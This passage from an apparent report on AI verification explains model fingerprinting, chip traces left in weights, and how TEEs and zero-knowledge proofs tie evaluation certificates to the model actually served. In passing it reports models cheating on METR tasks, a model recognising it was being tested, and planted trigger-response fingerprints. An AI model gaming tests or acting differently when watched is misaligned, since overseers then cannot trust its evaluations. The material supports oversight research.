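Zhang and colleagues tested the method on model families including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama2-7B. They report that it still recognised derived models after fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation, with fewer false matches than earlier methods. The verifier needs the weights of both models. Zhang and colleagues consider this reasonable for a court-appointed expert, who could get temporary access, but an investigator who can only use the suspect model through a website cannot apply the method.

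Models are harder to recognise after heavier modifications. According to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), long further training or pruning that removes whole parts of the model can change the weights so much that comparing them becomes unreliable. Some methods therefore compare the models' internal activity. One of these, REEF, gives two models the same 200 questions and scores the similarity of their internal states from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 is supposed to mean that the models are unrelated.

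Tang and colleagues computed this kind of score for seven models, none of which derives from another. All 21 pairs scored between 0.61 and 0.80. REEF's scores are too high partly because it uses only 200 questions and thousands of internal values per question, so even two sets of random numbers can score 0.976. But Tang and colleagues had already corrected their scores for this error. When they replaced the seven models' weights with random ones, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so training itself seems to make models more alike. A small Qwen3 model scored higher against a Qwen2.5 model (0.685) than against its own fine-tuned version (0.674). The Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 models both come from Alibaba and may share much of their training data, which makes them hard to tell apart, but a regulator would have to distinguish such models.

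Their own method, TrFP, records how strongly each layer of the model changes the internal state, how that change differs between neighbouring layers, and how far the state has moved from its starting point. They report that TrFP separates related from unrelated models and survives fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation and merging. The fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 megabytes, so a register could store one for every model. Other researchers should test TrFP before anyone relies on it, because REEF also looked convincing when it was new.

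### Fingerprints measured from behaviour

An investigator without the weights can still ask the model questions. LLMmap, which Dario Pasquini and colleagues presented in 2025, sends a model as few as eight chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models. It identified 42 versions with more than 95 per cent accuracy, even when the operator had added instructions. An error rate of up to 5 per cent is acceptable for picking out suspects but much too high to justify a penalty. The test also identifies versions rather than tracing descent, and a heavily fine-tuned copy may answer quite differently from the original.

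*SeedPrints* (2026) looks for a trait that should last longer. Before training begins, a model's random starting weights already make it prefer some words to others. These preferences depend on the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, and *SeedPrints* reports that traces of them remain measurable throughout training. Most other fingerprints develop only after a lot of training, so they become unreliable if someone takes an early version of a model and repeats most of its training. The experiments covered Llama-type and Qwen-type models.

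A shared seed is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because developers often pick the same seeds, such as 42 or 1234. Two developers with the same seed, software and model design would start from the same weights without either copying the other.

### Fingerprints planted during training

A developer can also teach a model a secret response. In 2024 Jiashu Xu and colleagues fine-tuned 11 models to answer a few nonsensical prompts with the Japanese word for "hedgehog". The models otherwise behaved normally, and the response survived further fine-tuning by users. An unrelated model is unlikely to give this answer, so a few correct replies are strong evidence that a model derives from the fine-tuned one. The developer can collect these replies through an ordinary website.

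Each check reveals the prompts it uses to whoever runs the suspect model, who can then block them, so a developer needs a large supply. In 2025, Anshul Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 such prompts in a Llama model with 8 billion weights and reported that this did not make the model less useful. At ten prompts per check, that supply would last for about 2,450 checks.

The developer has to plant the prompts before release, so this method can't help with models that are already public. Planting also changes the weights, so it should happen before an auditor tests the model or anyone registers its hash.

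### One real match and a hundred false ones

Suppose that a fingerprint test wrongly matches two unrelated models only 0.1 per cent of the time. An investigator compares a suspect model with a register of 100,000 unrelated models and can expect:

100,000 × 0.001 = 100 false matches.

If the suspect model derives from one further entry in the register, and the test finds it, the investigator has 101 matches, of which only one is right, so each has about a 1 per cent chance of being correct. The same test is much more useful to a developer who already suspects one particular model, because a single comparison has only a 0.1 per cent chance of a false match.

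To keep the chance of any false match in the whole register to about 1 per cent, the investigator would need a test that errs at most once in 10 million comparisons. Published experiments are far too small to show this. *AWM* (2025), another method based on the weights, found every related pair in a set of 150 pairs with false matches limited to 1 per cent. Even if all 150 pairs had been unrelated and none had matched, the true error rate could still have been as high as about 2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, which would mean 2,000 false matches in the register. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 unrelated pairs without an error.

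Those pairs would also have to be varied. Fourteen models make 91 pairs, so a large number of pairs can come from a few developers who trained on much the same text. In an actual register, false matches would probably cluster among models with similar training text.

The register could make the search easier by recording which model each entry derives from. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 entries were models trained from scratch, the investigator could compare the suspect model with those first and expect one false match instead of 100. A second test would remove most of the remaining false matches, unless similar training data caused them in both tests.

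A similarity score between two models means little unless it is known how often unrelated models score as high. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI publicly accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, based on a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the two models' attention weights. Huawei denied it, and critics replied that the same measure gave high scores to other pairs of models with no known connection.

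### Claiming someone else's model

A dishonest developer can also use fingerprints to claim a model that a competitor trained. The register might then issue a genuine entry on false grounds, or a court might order the real developer to stop selling its own product.

Whether a claimant can fake evidence of copying depends on the kind of fingerprint. Zhang and colleagues explain that in a behavioural test, a claimant can search for questions that independently trained models answer alike, then present the similarity as proof of copying. They found a similar weakness in HuRef, which uses the weights but also depends on chosen inputs. Neither fraud requires access to the competitor's training records. The defence is to let a neutral verifier choose the questions, or to use a fingerprint such as SELF that doesn't need any.

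Even a genuine fingerprint can't show which of two developers copied the other's model, because resemblance is the same in both directions. The developers need to prove who had the model first.

A dated commitment can help a developer show that it had the weights first. Before release, the developer combines the weights with a long random number, hashes the result and puts the hash in a public log. Suppose it logs the hash on 1 March and releases the model on 1 April. A copier who downloads the model that day can't produce a log entry from March. If a dispute goes to court, the developer shows the weights and the random number to an expert, who hashes them again and checks that the result matches the log entry. The developer can also include the secret prompts of a planted fingerprint in the same commitment. Otherwise a copier could plant his own prompts in the stolen model and appear to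 have an equally good claim.

The log shows that someone had the weights on a certain date, but not that they trained the model. A thief could log stolen weights before the developer does. Developers can guard against this by logging their checkpoints from the first day of training. A register should also limit how many fingerprints one claimant can log. With a false-match rate of 0.1 per cent, someone who logs 1,000 unrelated fingerprints has about a 63 per cent chance that at least one matches any given model.

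The trainer also has the training data and checkpoints, which a copier doesn't. A verifier can test these by re-running parts of the training, though the method is not infallible.

Unpublished training data settled a dispute over copied weights within days. In June 2024 users noticed that Llama3-V, a model released by three students in the United States, closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from a group at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. The weights weren't identical, so their hashes would not have matched, but they looked like the Chinese model's weights with a little random noise added. The Chinese group had trained its model to read ancient characters on bamboo slips, using its own unpublished scans. Llama3-V could also read these characters, and it made the same mistakes. The students withdrew their model, and two of them apologised.

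### Traces of the chip in the weights

Weights can also contain evidence about the hardware that produced them. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, an analysis of the weights of Chinese models. He concluded that six recent models had started on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which require a US licence for export to China. Nobody has reported such a licence.

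DePue's method depends on how a chip fills in a model's random starting weights. The chip divides the work among thousands of parallel threads, each of which produces its own sequence of numbers. Kasanmascheff repeats DePue's simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. With 48 threads, the first thread fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 threads, the same three numbers go in positions 1, 41 and 81.

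The number of threads depends on the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives 132 processing units for Nvidia's older Hopper chips, 148 for the Blackwell B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300, with 2,048 threads per unit. The first thread's second number therefore lands in a different place on each:

Hopper: 132 × 2,048 + 1 = position 270,337  
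B200 or B300: 148 × 2,048 + 1 = position 303,105  
GB200 or GB300: 152 × 2,048 + 1 = position 311,297

Training overwrites most of a model's starting values, but some survive. For example, weights for symbols that never occur in the training data may keep their starting values. DePue searched for the combination of seed and thread layout that reproduces the surviving values.

DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations, so some would match by chance, as happens when searching a large register. A coincidence with odds of one in a trillion should turn up about six times. He calculated that the best accidental match would stand about 8 standard deviations above ordinary random variation. The strongest result for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. He also checked the recovered settings on weights he had kept out of the search. The method gave the right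 answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Developer's earlier model with a Hopper pattern | Matching chips | Estimated number of chips used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April | DeepSeek-V3 | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April | DeepSeek-V3 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | June | MiniMax-M2.7 | B200 or B300 | 500–600 |
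| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July | Kimi K2.5 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) | October | Ling-3.0-flash | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro (Moonshot AI) | November | Kimi K2.5 | GB200 or GB300 | None; may be K3 with further training |

DePue confirmed the result on real chips for two of the six. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's weights bit for bit. Of the remaining 24 rows, 16 were highly correlated and training had partly changed the other 8, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian news report. An older H100 reproduced none of the preserved rows, but reproduced all 57,344 surviving values of DeepSeek-V3, which the B300 could not. For Kimi K3, a rented GB200 reproduced all 13 rows tested.

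The main alternative explanation is an AMD chip, the MI300X, which produces the same layouts if its operator activates only 148 or 152 of its 304 units. DePue could rule this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash because AMD and Nvidia chips calculate some values slightly differently. Kasanmascheff reports that of the 377 surviving values that distinguish the two, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. For the other five models, DePue considers AMD very unlikely because the developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in this odd way. AMD's chip also needs a licence for China, so using it wouldn't clear the developers.

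### What the traces leave open

The traces show which type of chip produced the starting weights. The chip counts in the table are much less certain than the chip types, because they assume that training continued on the same hardware and depend on how long and how efficiently the chips ran. DePue's full range for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is 250 to 4,500 chips. For DeepSeek-V3, however, the same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048.

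A chip leaves the same pattern whether it is in Shenzhen or Thailand. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, alleged in July 2026 that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. DePue's result for Kimi K3 is consistent with both allegations but can't distinguish between them or show that anyone broke the law. All six models came out before the US rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, and Tom's Hardware understood that Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwell chips abroad. An investigator would need contracts, shipping records or location checks to establish a violation.

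A Hopper pattern is even less informative, because it can't distinguish the H800, a version Nvidia made for China, from the H100 and H200. DePue found Hopper patterns in the newest models he could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun.

The method sometimes finds nothing, as when DePue recovered no pattern from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It needs published weights, so it can't be used on models that a company offers only through a website. Some starting values must also have survived training, and they must have come from a GPU running software whose layout the investigator knows. Developers who know about the test can avoid leaving traces, so it may work best on models released before November 2026.

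DePue recovered the seeds from the published weights and found that DeepSeek had used the same one for V3 and V4-Flash. Knowing a model's seed therefore shouldn't be enough to win an ownership dispute, because the claimant may have recovered it the same way.

Independent confirmation is limited so far. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but only DePue vouches for this, and he didn't name them. Soha also cites an analysis from 14 November which found that the public code came with data for only five sets of weights, and none for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Repeating them should be fairly cheap, because anyone can download the weights, and the test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs only a rented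 B300.

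## Tying a test result to the model in use

A fingerprint can show that the model on a company's server descends from a registered one, but not whether it would help someone make a weapon. Regulators and customers learn that from evaluations. Before they rely on an evaluation certificate, they need to know exactly which test produced the result and whether the model in use is the one that was tested.

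### A specimen certificate

Suppose a developer may sell version 3 of its model only if the model correctly answers fewer than 20 per cent of a set of questions about dangerous biology. An auditor might issue a certificate like this invented example.

| Field | Specimen entry | What someone could misrepresent if it were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | SHA-256 hash of the signed manifest | The developer could show the certificate beside another model called version 3 |
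| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) | Hash of the text | The developer could tell the model to avoid biology during the test and delete the instruction afterwards |
| Tools | None | A model tested without web search could go on sale with it |
| Test software | Version 2.1 and its hash; up to 8,000 tokens per answer | The software could give the model too little room to work out its answers |
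| Task set | Version 5, 500 short-answer questions, and its hash | The auditor could have used an easier or harder set |
| Scoring rule | One attempt per question; refusals counted separately | Refusals could pass for ignorance |
| Date | 2 November 2026 | An old result could pass for a recent one |
| Result | 92 right (18.4%), no refusals | A bare "pass" would hide how close the score was to the limit |
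| Evaluator | Name, register number and digital signature | The developer could have tested its own model |

Some of these details have to stay secret, because questions about dangerous biology shouldn't be public and many developers keep their system prompts private. The auditor can hash each text together with a long random number, put only the hash on the certificate, and show the text to a regulator if there is a dispute.

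The developer wants a low score on this test, and counting refusals as wrong answers would be an easy way to get one. A model that could answer 300 questions correctly but refused them all would score zero, yet anyone who got past the refusals would have all 300 answers.

The result should include the number of questions, because it determines how far luck could have moved the score. For 92 right answers out of 500, the 95 per cent range is:

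18.4% ± 1.96 × √(0.184 × 0.816 ÷ 500) = 18.4% ± 3.4 points.

The model's true rate on questions of this kind could therefore be as high as 21.8 per cent, above the limit.

A developer can also exploit luck by testing repeatedly. A model with a true rate of 21 per cent has about a 27 per cent chance of scoring below 20 per cent on one set of 500 questions. If the developer orders five tests with different questions, the chance of at least one score below 20 per cent is 1 − 0.73⁵, or about 80 per cent. The developer could then show only the best result, on a certificate whose every field is true. Requiring auditors to enter each test in a public log before it begins would draw attention to any test without a published result.

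### One name, two scores

Two results from 2026 show how much a score depends on the less conspicuous fields. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzles resembling video games, in which the player has to work out the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September and published two scores on the same day. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard test software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory.

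Both scores are genuine. The foundation uses the lower one to compare models, because all of them can use the standard software. But a regulator who wants to know what the model could do when used by skilled people should look at the higher one. If a rule set a limit of 70 per cent, the choice of software would decide whether the model passed.

The other result depends on the scoring rule. METR, a US non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

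For example, suppose a model tries 20 tasks that each take a person 50 hours. It solves six honestly, reaches the required result on six more by cheating, and fails the other eight. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30 per cent and the time horizon is shorter than 50 hours. Counting it as success raises the rate to 60 per cent and the horizon to more than 50 hours.

METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the 270-hour estimate means little by itself. Discarding the cheating would still be a mistake, because a regulator may care more about a model that exploits loopholes than about one that fails. An auditor can report cheating on a separate line, as with refusals.

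When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a ranking that a different version of the model had earned. That version had placed second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It was an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. After LMArena added the released version, it came 32nd. Meta's announcement did mention the experimental version, but LMArena said the company should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters.

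Nobody forged the ranking, and the votes were real, but the ranked model was not the one released. A hash of the ranked model's weights, published beside the score, would have exposed the mismatch within minutes, because anyone could download the released files, hash them and compare.

### An evaluator runs the test

The simplest way to get a trustworthy result is for someone other than the developer to run the test. The evaluator chooses the questions and the software, sends the questions to the model, scores the answers and signs the certificate. This works even for large models, since ARC Prize and METR evaluate some of the most advanced ones. The computing costs about the same as ordinary use of the model, and the evaluator's staff may well cost more than the computing.

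The reader of the certificate has to trust the evaluator and often the developer. An evaluator who reaches the model over the internet can't hash its weights and has to copy the hash from the developer. The developer can also keep the questions and train its next model on them. Handing over the weights would solve both problems, but few developers of closed models would risk it.

### A TEE runs the test

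*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a trusted execution environment (TEE) to run a test without the developer and the auditor revealing their secrets to each other. The auditor and the regulator first agree on the test program and the questions. The TEE starts from a published software image, creates a new pair of keys, and attests to the image and the public key. The developer checks this attestation and encrypts the weights with a key that only the TEE can recover. The auditor sends the test program and the questions in the same way.

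The TEE hashes the weights, the program and the questions, runs the test, and outputs a single overall result. It then signs a statement tying the result to the three hashes and publishes it in a public log. The model and the test program run in a sandbox, so neither can interfere with the hashing or signing.

The prototype ran on Amazon's hardware, so its users have to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware and letting each reader decide which attestation to believe. This makes the result more trustworthy but increases the risk of a leak, because breaking any one of the TEEs is enough to expose the weights and the questions. The developer shouldn't house the machine, because physical access can expose the attestation keys.

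The model was Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, rounded to 4 bits each. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an unrounded copy on an ordinary graphics processor. The paper's summary gives a cost 21.7 times that of the graphics processor, but that figure is for a main processor without protection. With protection, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the graphics processor.

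Most of that gap came from using a main processor, and it has since narrowed. Schnabl and colleagues expected graphics processors with TEEs to bring the overhead down to about five times. On the protected B200s that Asad and Grunseid tested, the loss was only a few per cent. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) ran models with up to 14 billion weights on a protected H100. Eight B200s have about 1.4 terabytes of memory, enough in principle for 400 billion weights at 16 bits each, so the technique should extend to much larger models than either of the last two teams tested.

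### A proof covers the test

A developer can also avoid special hardware by attaching a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. The proof shows, without revealing the model's weights, that the answer was computed correctly. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, much like a hash. The evaluator then sends the questions, and the developer returns the answers with proofs. The evaluator checks each proof against the commitment and scores the answers. The developer sees the questions, but it can't swap in a different model afterward because it has already committed to the weights.

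Checking a proof can take less work than repeating the computation. Language models spend most of their time multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a developer multiplies table A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by table B, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), and claims that the product C has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 5, and multiplies tables by this pair instead of by each other:

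B times the pair: 2 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2 and 1 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 16  
A times that result: 1 × 2 + 2 × 16 = 34 and 3 × 2 + 4 × 16 = 70  
C times the pair: 4 × 1 + 6 × 5 = 34 and 10 × 1 + 12 × 5 = 70

The last two lines agree, so the verifier accepts C. If the developer had written 7 instead of 6, the last line would have begun with 39. With tables of 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. The verifier still needs the tables, so proof systems replace them with commitments and use more elaborate versions of the same random check.

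Like the toy signatures, proof systems calculate with remainders, which makes false results possible. For example, 3 and 100 leave the same remainder when divided by 97, so a developer could pass off one as the other. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for open models, prevents this by proving at every step that no number exceeds the divisor, which is about 2 billion.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues made an early proposal to package such proofs into evaluation certificates. Two of them worked at EZKL, which makes a toolkit for these proofs. The method required far too many computing resources for large language models. In a later comparison in *NanoZK* (2026), EZKL reached a model width of only 512 before running out of memory on a machine with 64 gigabytes. Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, has a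 width of 4,096.

Other systems handled that model. *ZKTorch* (2025) includes it among the models provable on one server. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of it. The same paper proposes a check that requires less computation, in which the developer commits to all the model's intermediate values and reveals only a sample. Each revealed portion takes a fraction of a millisecond to produce but verifies only that part of the computation.

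The largest advance came on 2 November 2026, when Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype that proves an answer came from Llama 4 Maverick, the model from the leaderboard case, which has about 400 billion weights. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an Argentine news report, says an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100, so 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

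Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the other time and storage requirements. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes 21 seconds to check on a single processor thread. Generating the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

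For a test of 500 multiple-choice questions, each filling the 1,024 tokens, the developer would need:

500 × 1,024 ÷ 110 = 4,655 seconds, or about 78 minutes on one H100.

At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, that would cost about $4. The evaluator would have to download 9.4 gigabytes of proofs. Using more threads hardly speeds up checking a single proof (it takes 17 seconds on 24 threads), so it is better to check 24 proofs in parallel. Checking all 500 this way would take about seven minutes if the computer has enough memory.

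FlashProve can't cover a test that needs long answers or many steps, because it handles at most 1,024 tokens. Sable handles up to 16,384. It takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents to prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 of them.

Both systems also change the model they prove. Ordinary inference isn't always exactly repeatable, so the proofs cover a version that calculates only with whole numbers. According to Solberg, FlashProve's whole-number version gave a different most likely next token from the 16-bit original at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions in two sets of text. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 13.7 per cent. The effect on test scores can be much smaller. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests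 of general knowledge and school mathematics. But when a score is near a legal limit, two points may decide which side it falls on, so a certificate for the whole-number version should apply only if the provider also serves that version.

A proof removes the need to trust a chip maker, but the evaluator still has to trust the program that checks the proof. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound. But according to Help Net Security, they don't promise that the published paper, the Lean protocol and the working code all match.

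| | Evaluator runs the test | TEE runs the test | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to trust | The evaluator, and the developer if it keeps the weights | The chip maker and whoever guards the server | The authors of the proof system and its checking program |
| Who sees the questions | The evaluator, and usually the developer | Only the auditor and the regulator | The evaluator and the developer |
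| Largest model | The most advanced, such as GPT-6 Astra | 8 billion weights in 2025; 14 billion in KNOX in 2026 | 7 billion in ZKTorch in 2025; 400 billion in FlashProve in 2026 |
| Computing cost compared with ordinary use | About the same | About 48 times in 2025; a few per cent more on suitable GPUs in 2026 | 72 to 94 times in 2026 |

For most tests of advanced models, a TEE on a neutral party's premises looks like the best compromise, because it hides both the questions and the weights and can handle long tasks. Proofs make more sense for short tests between parties that don't trust each other's chips. An authentic certificate can still mislead, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to recognise that it was being tested in about 13 per cent of automated tests, according to G4Media's *„Cred că mă testați”*.

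### Which model is answering?

A customer who pays for version 3 of a model sees only the answers, which could come from a cheaper model. The provider might be the developer itself or another company that hosts the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that advertises a model with 70 billion weights and serves one with 8 billion. A good test must rarely flag honest providers, rarely miss a substitution, and still work when the provider tries to evade it.

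One approach is to compare the provider's answers with those of the genuine model. In "Model Equality Testing" (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin collected several answers per prompt from both and measured how much the two sets differed. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test detected a typical alteration about 77 per cent of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that the answers from 11 differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

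The 11 providers aren't necessarily dishonest. A provider may round the weights to save memory, add a default system prompt, or use a different temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. A test that flags all such differences will wrongly flag many honest companies, but a more tolerant test may miss a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model.

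*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish a change in settings from a change of model. It scores each answer by how many standard deviations more surprising it would be, coming from the advertised model, than that model's typical answers. Suppose an investigator sends 200 requests. If an honest provider raises the temperature, all 200 scores might rise by about 1. If a dishonest provider uses another model for 10 per cent of requests, 180 scores stay near 0, while the other 20 might be around 4. The average then rises by only 0.4, less than for the honest provider, but the 20 extreme scores stand out.

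The paper reports that other tests which tolerate the same honest settings have no power to detect a 10 per cent substitution with 200 requests. Its own method requires the investigator to score every answer with the advertised model, which is easy for a published model on someone else's server but impossible for an outsider to do for a closed model without the developer's help. A provider might also recognise an investigator's requests and treat them better than a customer's, so the test requests should look like ordinary traffic.

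Attestation ties a test result to the model in use more directly. In the system by Schnabl and colleagues, the TEE that serves customers first fetches the audit's signed statement from the public log. It then hashes the weights the provider loads and stops if the hash doesn't match that of the audited model. With every answer, the customer gets a signed statement that links the prompt, the answer, the test result and the hash of the weights. A customer who receives a harmful answer can take this statement to the regulator as evidence against the certificate.

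KNOX applies the same idea to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email. It hashes the weights once at the start, then records the input and output of every call to the model. Each record goes into a chain of hashes, so removing or reordering one changes the final value, which the hardware signs. An inspector recalculates the chain, checks the signature, and compares the hash of the weights with the one on the certificate. KNOX also records which tools the agent was allowed to use, so the inspector can check that field too. Duddu and colleagues found that KNOX added less than 1 per cent to the running time, not counting the overhead of the TEE itself.

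These records show which model acted but don't show whether it acted well. KNOX uses another language model to judge whether the agent's disclosures of personal data comply with privacy law. When the agent was Gemma-3-12B, the judge blocked only 81.8 per cent of the unlawful disclosures, and an inspector would have found a valid signature on each mistaken approval. Like Intel and AMD, KNOX also excludes physical attacks from its threat model, although a dishonest provider could carry them out.

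A provider could use proofs instead. According to Infobae, one use Anthropic suggests for FlashProve is supporting regulators who allow only approved models. Proving every answer would be too expensive for most services, but random checks could be enough. If a provider sends 10 per cent of requests to another model, it can't produce valid proofs for those answers. A random sample of 29 requests has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that went to the other model.

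By Help Net Security's figures, proving 1 per cent of all requests would add 72 to 94 per cent to the provider's GPU time. The provider must not know in advance which requests someone will check, and it must always serve the whole-number version of the model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. An honest provider that used ordinary inference would therefore fail a strict check. FlashProve has a looser setting for such replies, but that setting gives weaker assurance.

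FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, which most chatbots use to vary their answers. Solberg adds that a reply the provider has cut short still passes as complete. Sable checks sampling and the end of the reply, but it would eventually leak the weights of a closed model.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use. Fifteen of them build on technology that major providers already sell, but none is adequate against a government that runs the model itself and has the resources to deceive inspectors. For ordinary commercial providers, attestation and random checks should make substituting another model not worth the risk, since a single attested answer with the wrong hash proves a breach.

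### When a certificate should lapse

Developers update their models often, and a strict hash check would void the certificate each time. Repeating all the tests after each update would be slow and expensive. But if a certificate stayed valid through every update, a developer could have a harmless model certified and then change it step by step into a dangerous one.

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning after they go on sale, changes that the provider planned and described in the first assessment don't count. The same principle could work for other models if the auditor listed on the certificate which changes it would survive. A reasonable list might look like this:

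| Change | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|
| Further training | Lapses at once |
| Rounded weights | Doesn't cover the rounded copy until a comparison test |
| New tool, such as web search | Doesn't cover use with the tool |
| New system prompt | Lapses if the tested prompt helped the model pass |
| New servers or serving software | Continues after a spot check of the answers |
| Much better test software, with the model unchanged | The auditor repeats the test |
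| New product name or price | Continues |

Rounding a model's weights can change its test results. Schnabl and colleagues have a TEE round the weights and sign a statement linking the full model's hash to the rounded copy's, so that an audit of the smaller copy can support claims about the full model. The statement proves where the copy came from, but not that the two perform alike. In their experiment, the rounded model scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test and the full model scored 58.9 per cent. The models also differed in how much text they could process, so rounding may not explain the whole gap. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a gap that large could let the full model pass because of the weaker copy's score.

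A comparison test can take less work than a full audit because the auditor only has to look for differences. Suppose the old and new versions answer the same 500 questions. The old version again gets 92 right. The new one correctly answers 12 questions that the old one got wrong, but misses 4 that the old one got right, so it scores 100, or 20 per cent, and no longer meets the limit. The two versions differ on 16 questions. If neither were better, the new version would win at least 12 of these only about 4 per cent of the time, so the auditor has good reason to suspect a real change.

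An auditor comparing a new version of a model with the old one should use fresh questions, because the developer may have seen the earlier questions and trained the new version on them. The auditor has to run the fresh questions on both versions, so the developer has to keep the old one available, and the certificate could require that.

Urgent repairs need an exception. If a developer finds that its model leaks customers' passwords, it should be able to release a corrected version the same day without losing its certificate. A regulator could let the old certificate cover the repaired model for, say, 14 days, as long as the developer logs the new hash and the reason for the change before release. The developer shouldn't get another 14 days for a second repair until the auditor has tested the first. Otherwise, it could keep avoiding tests by releasing one repair after another.

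Certificates for unchanged models should also expire, because people keep finding better ways to use the same weights. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 37 points with different test software. An auditor who had certified the lower score would have to test the model again once the better software became available, even if every hash still matched.
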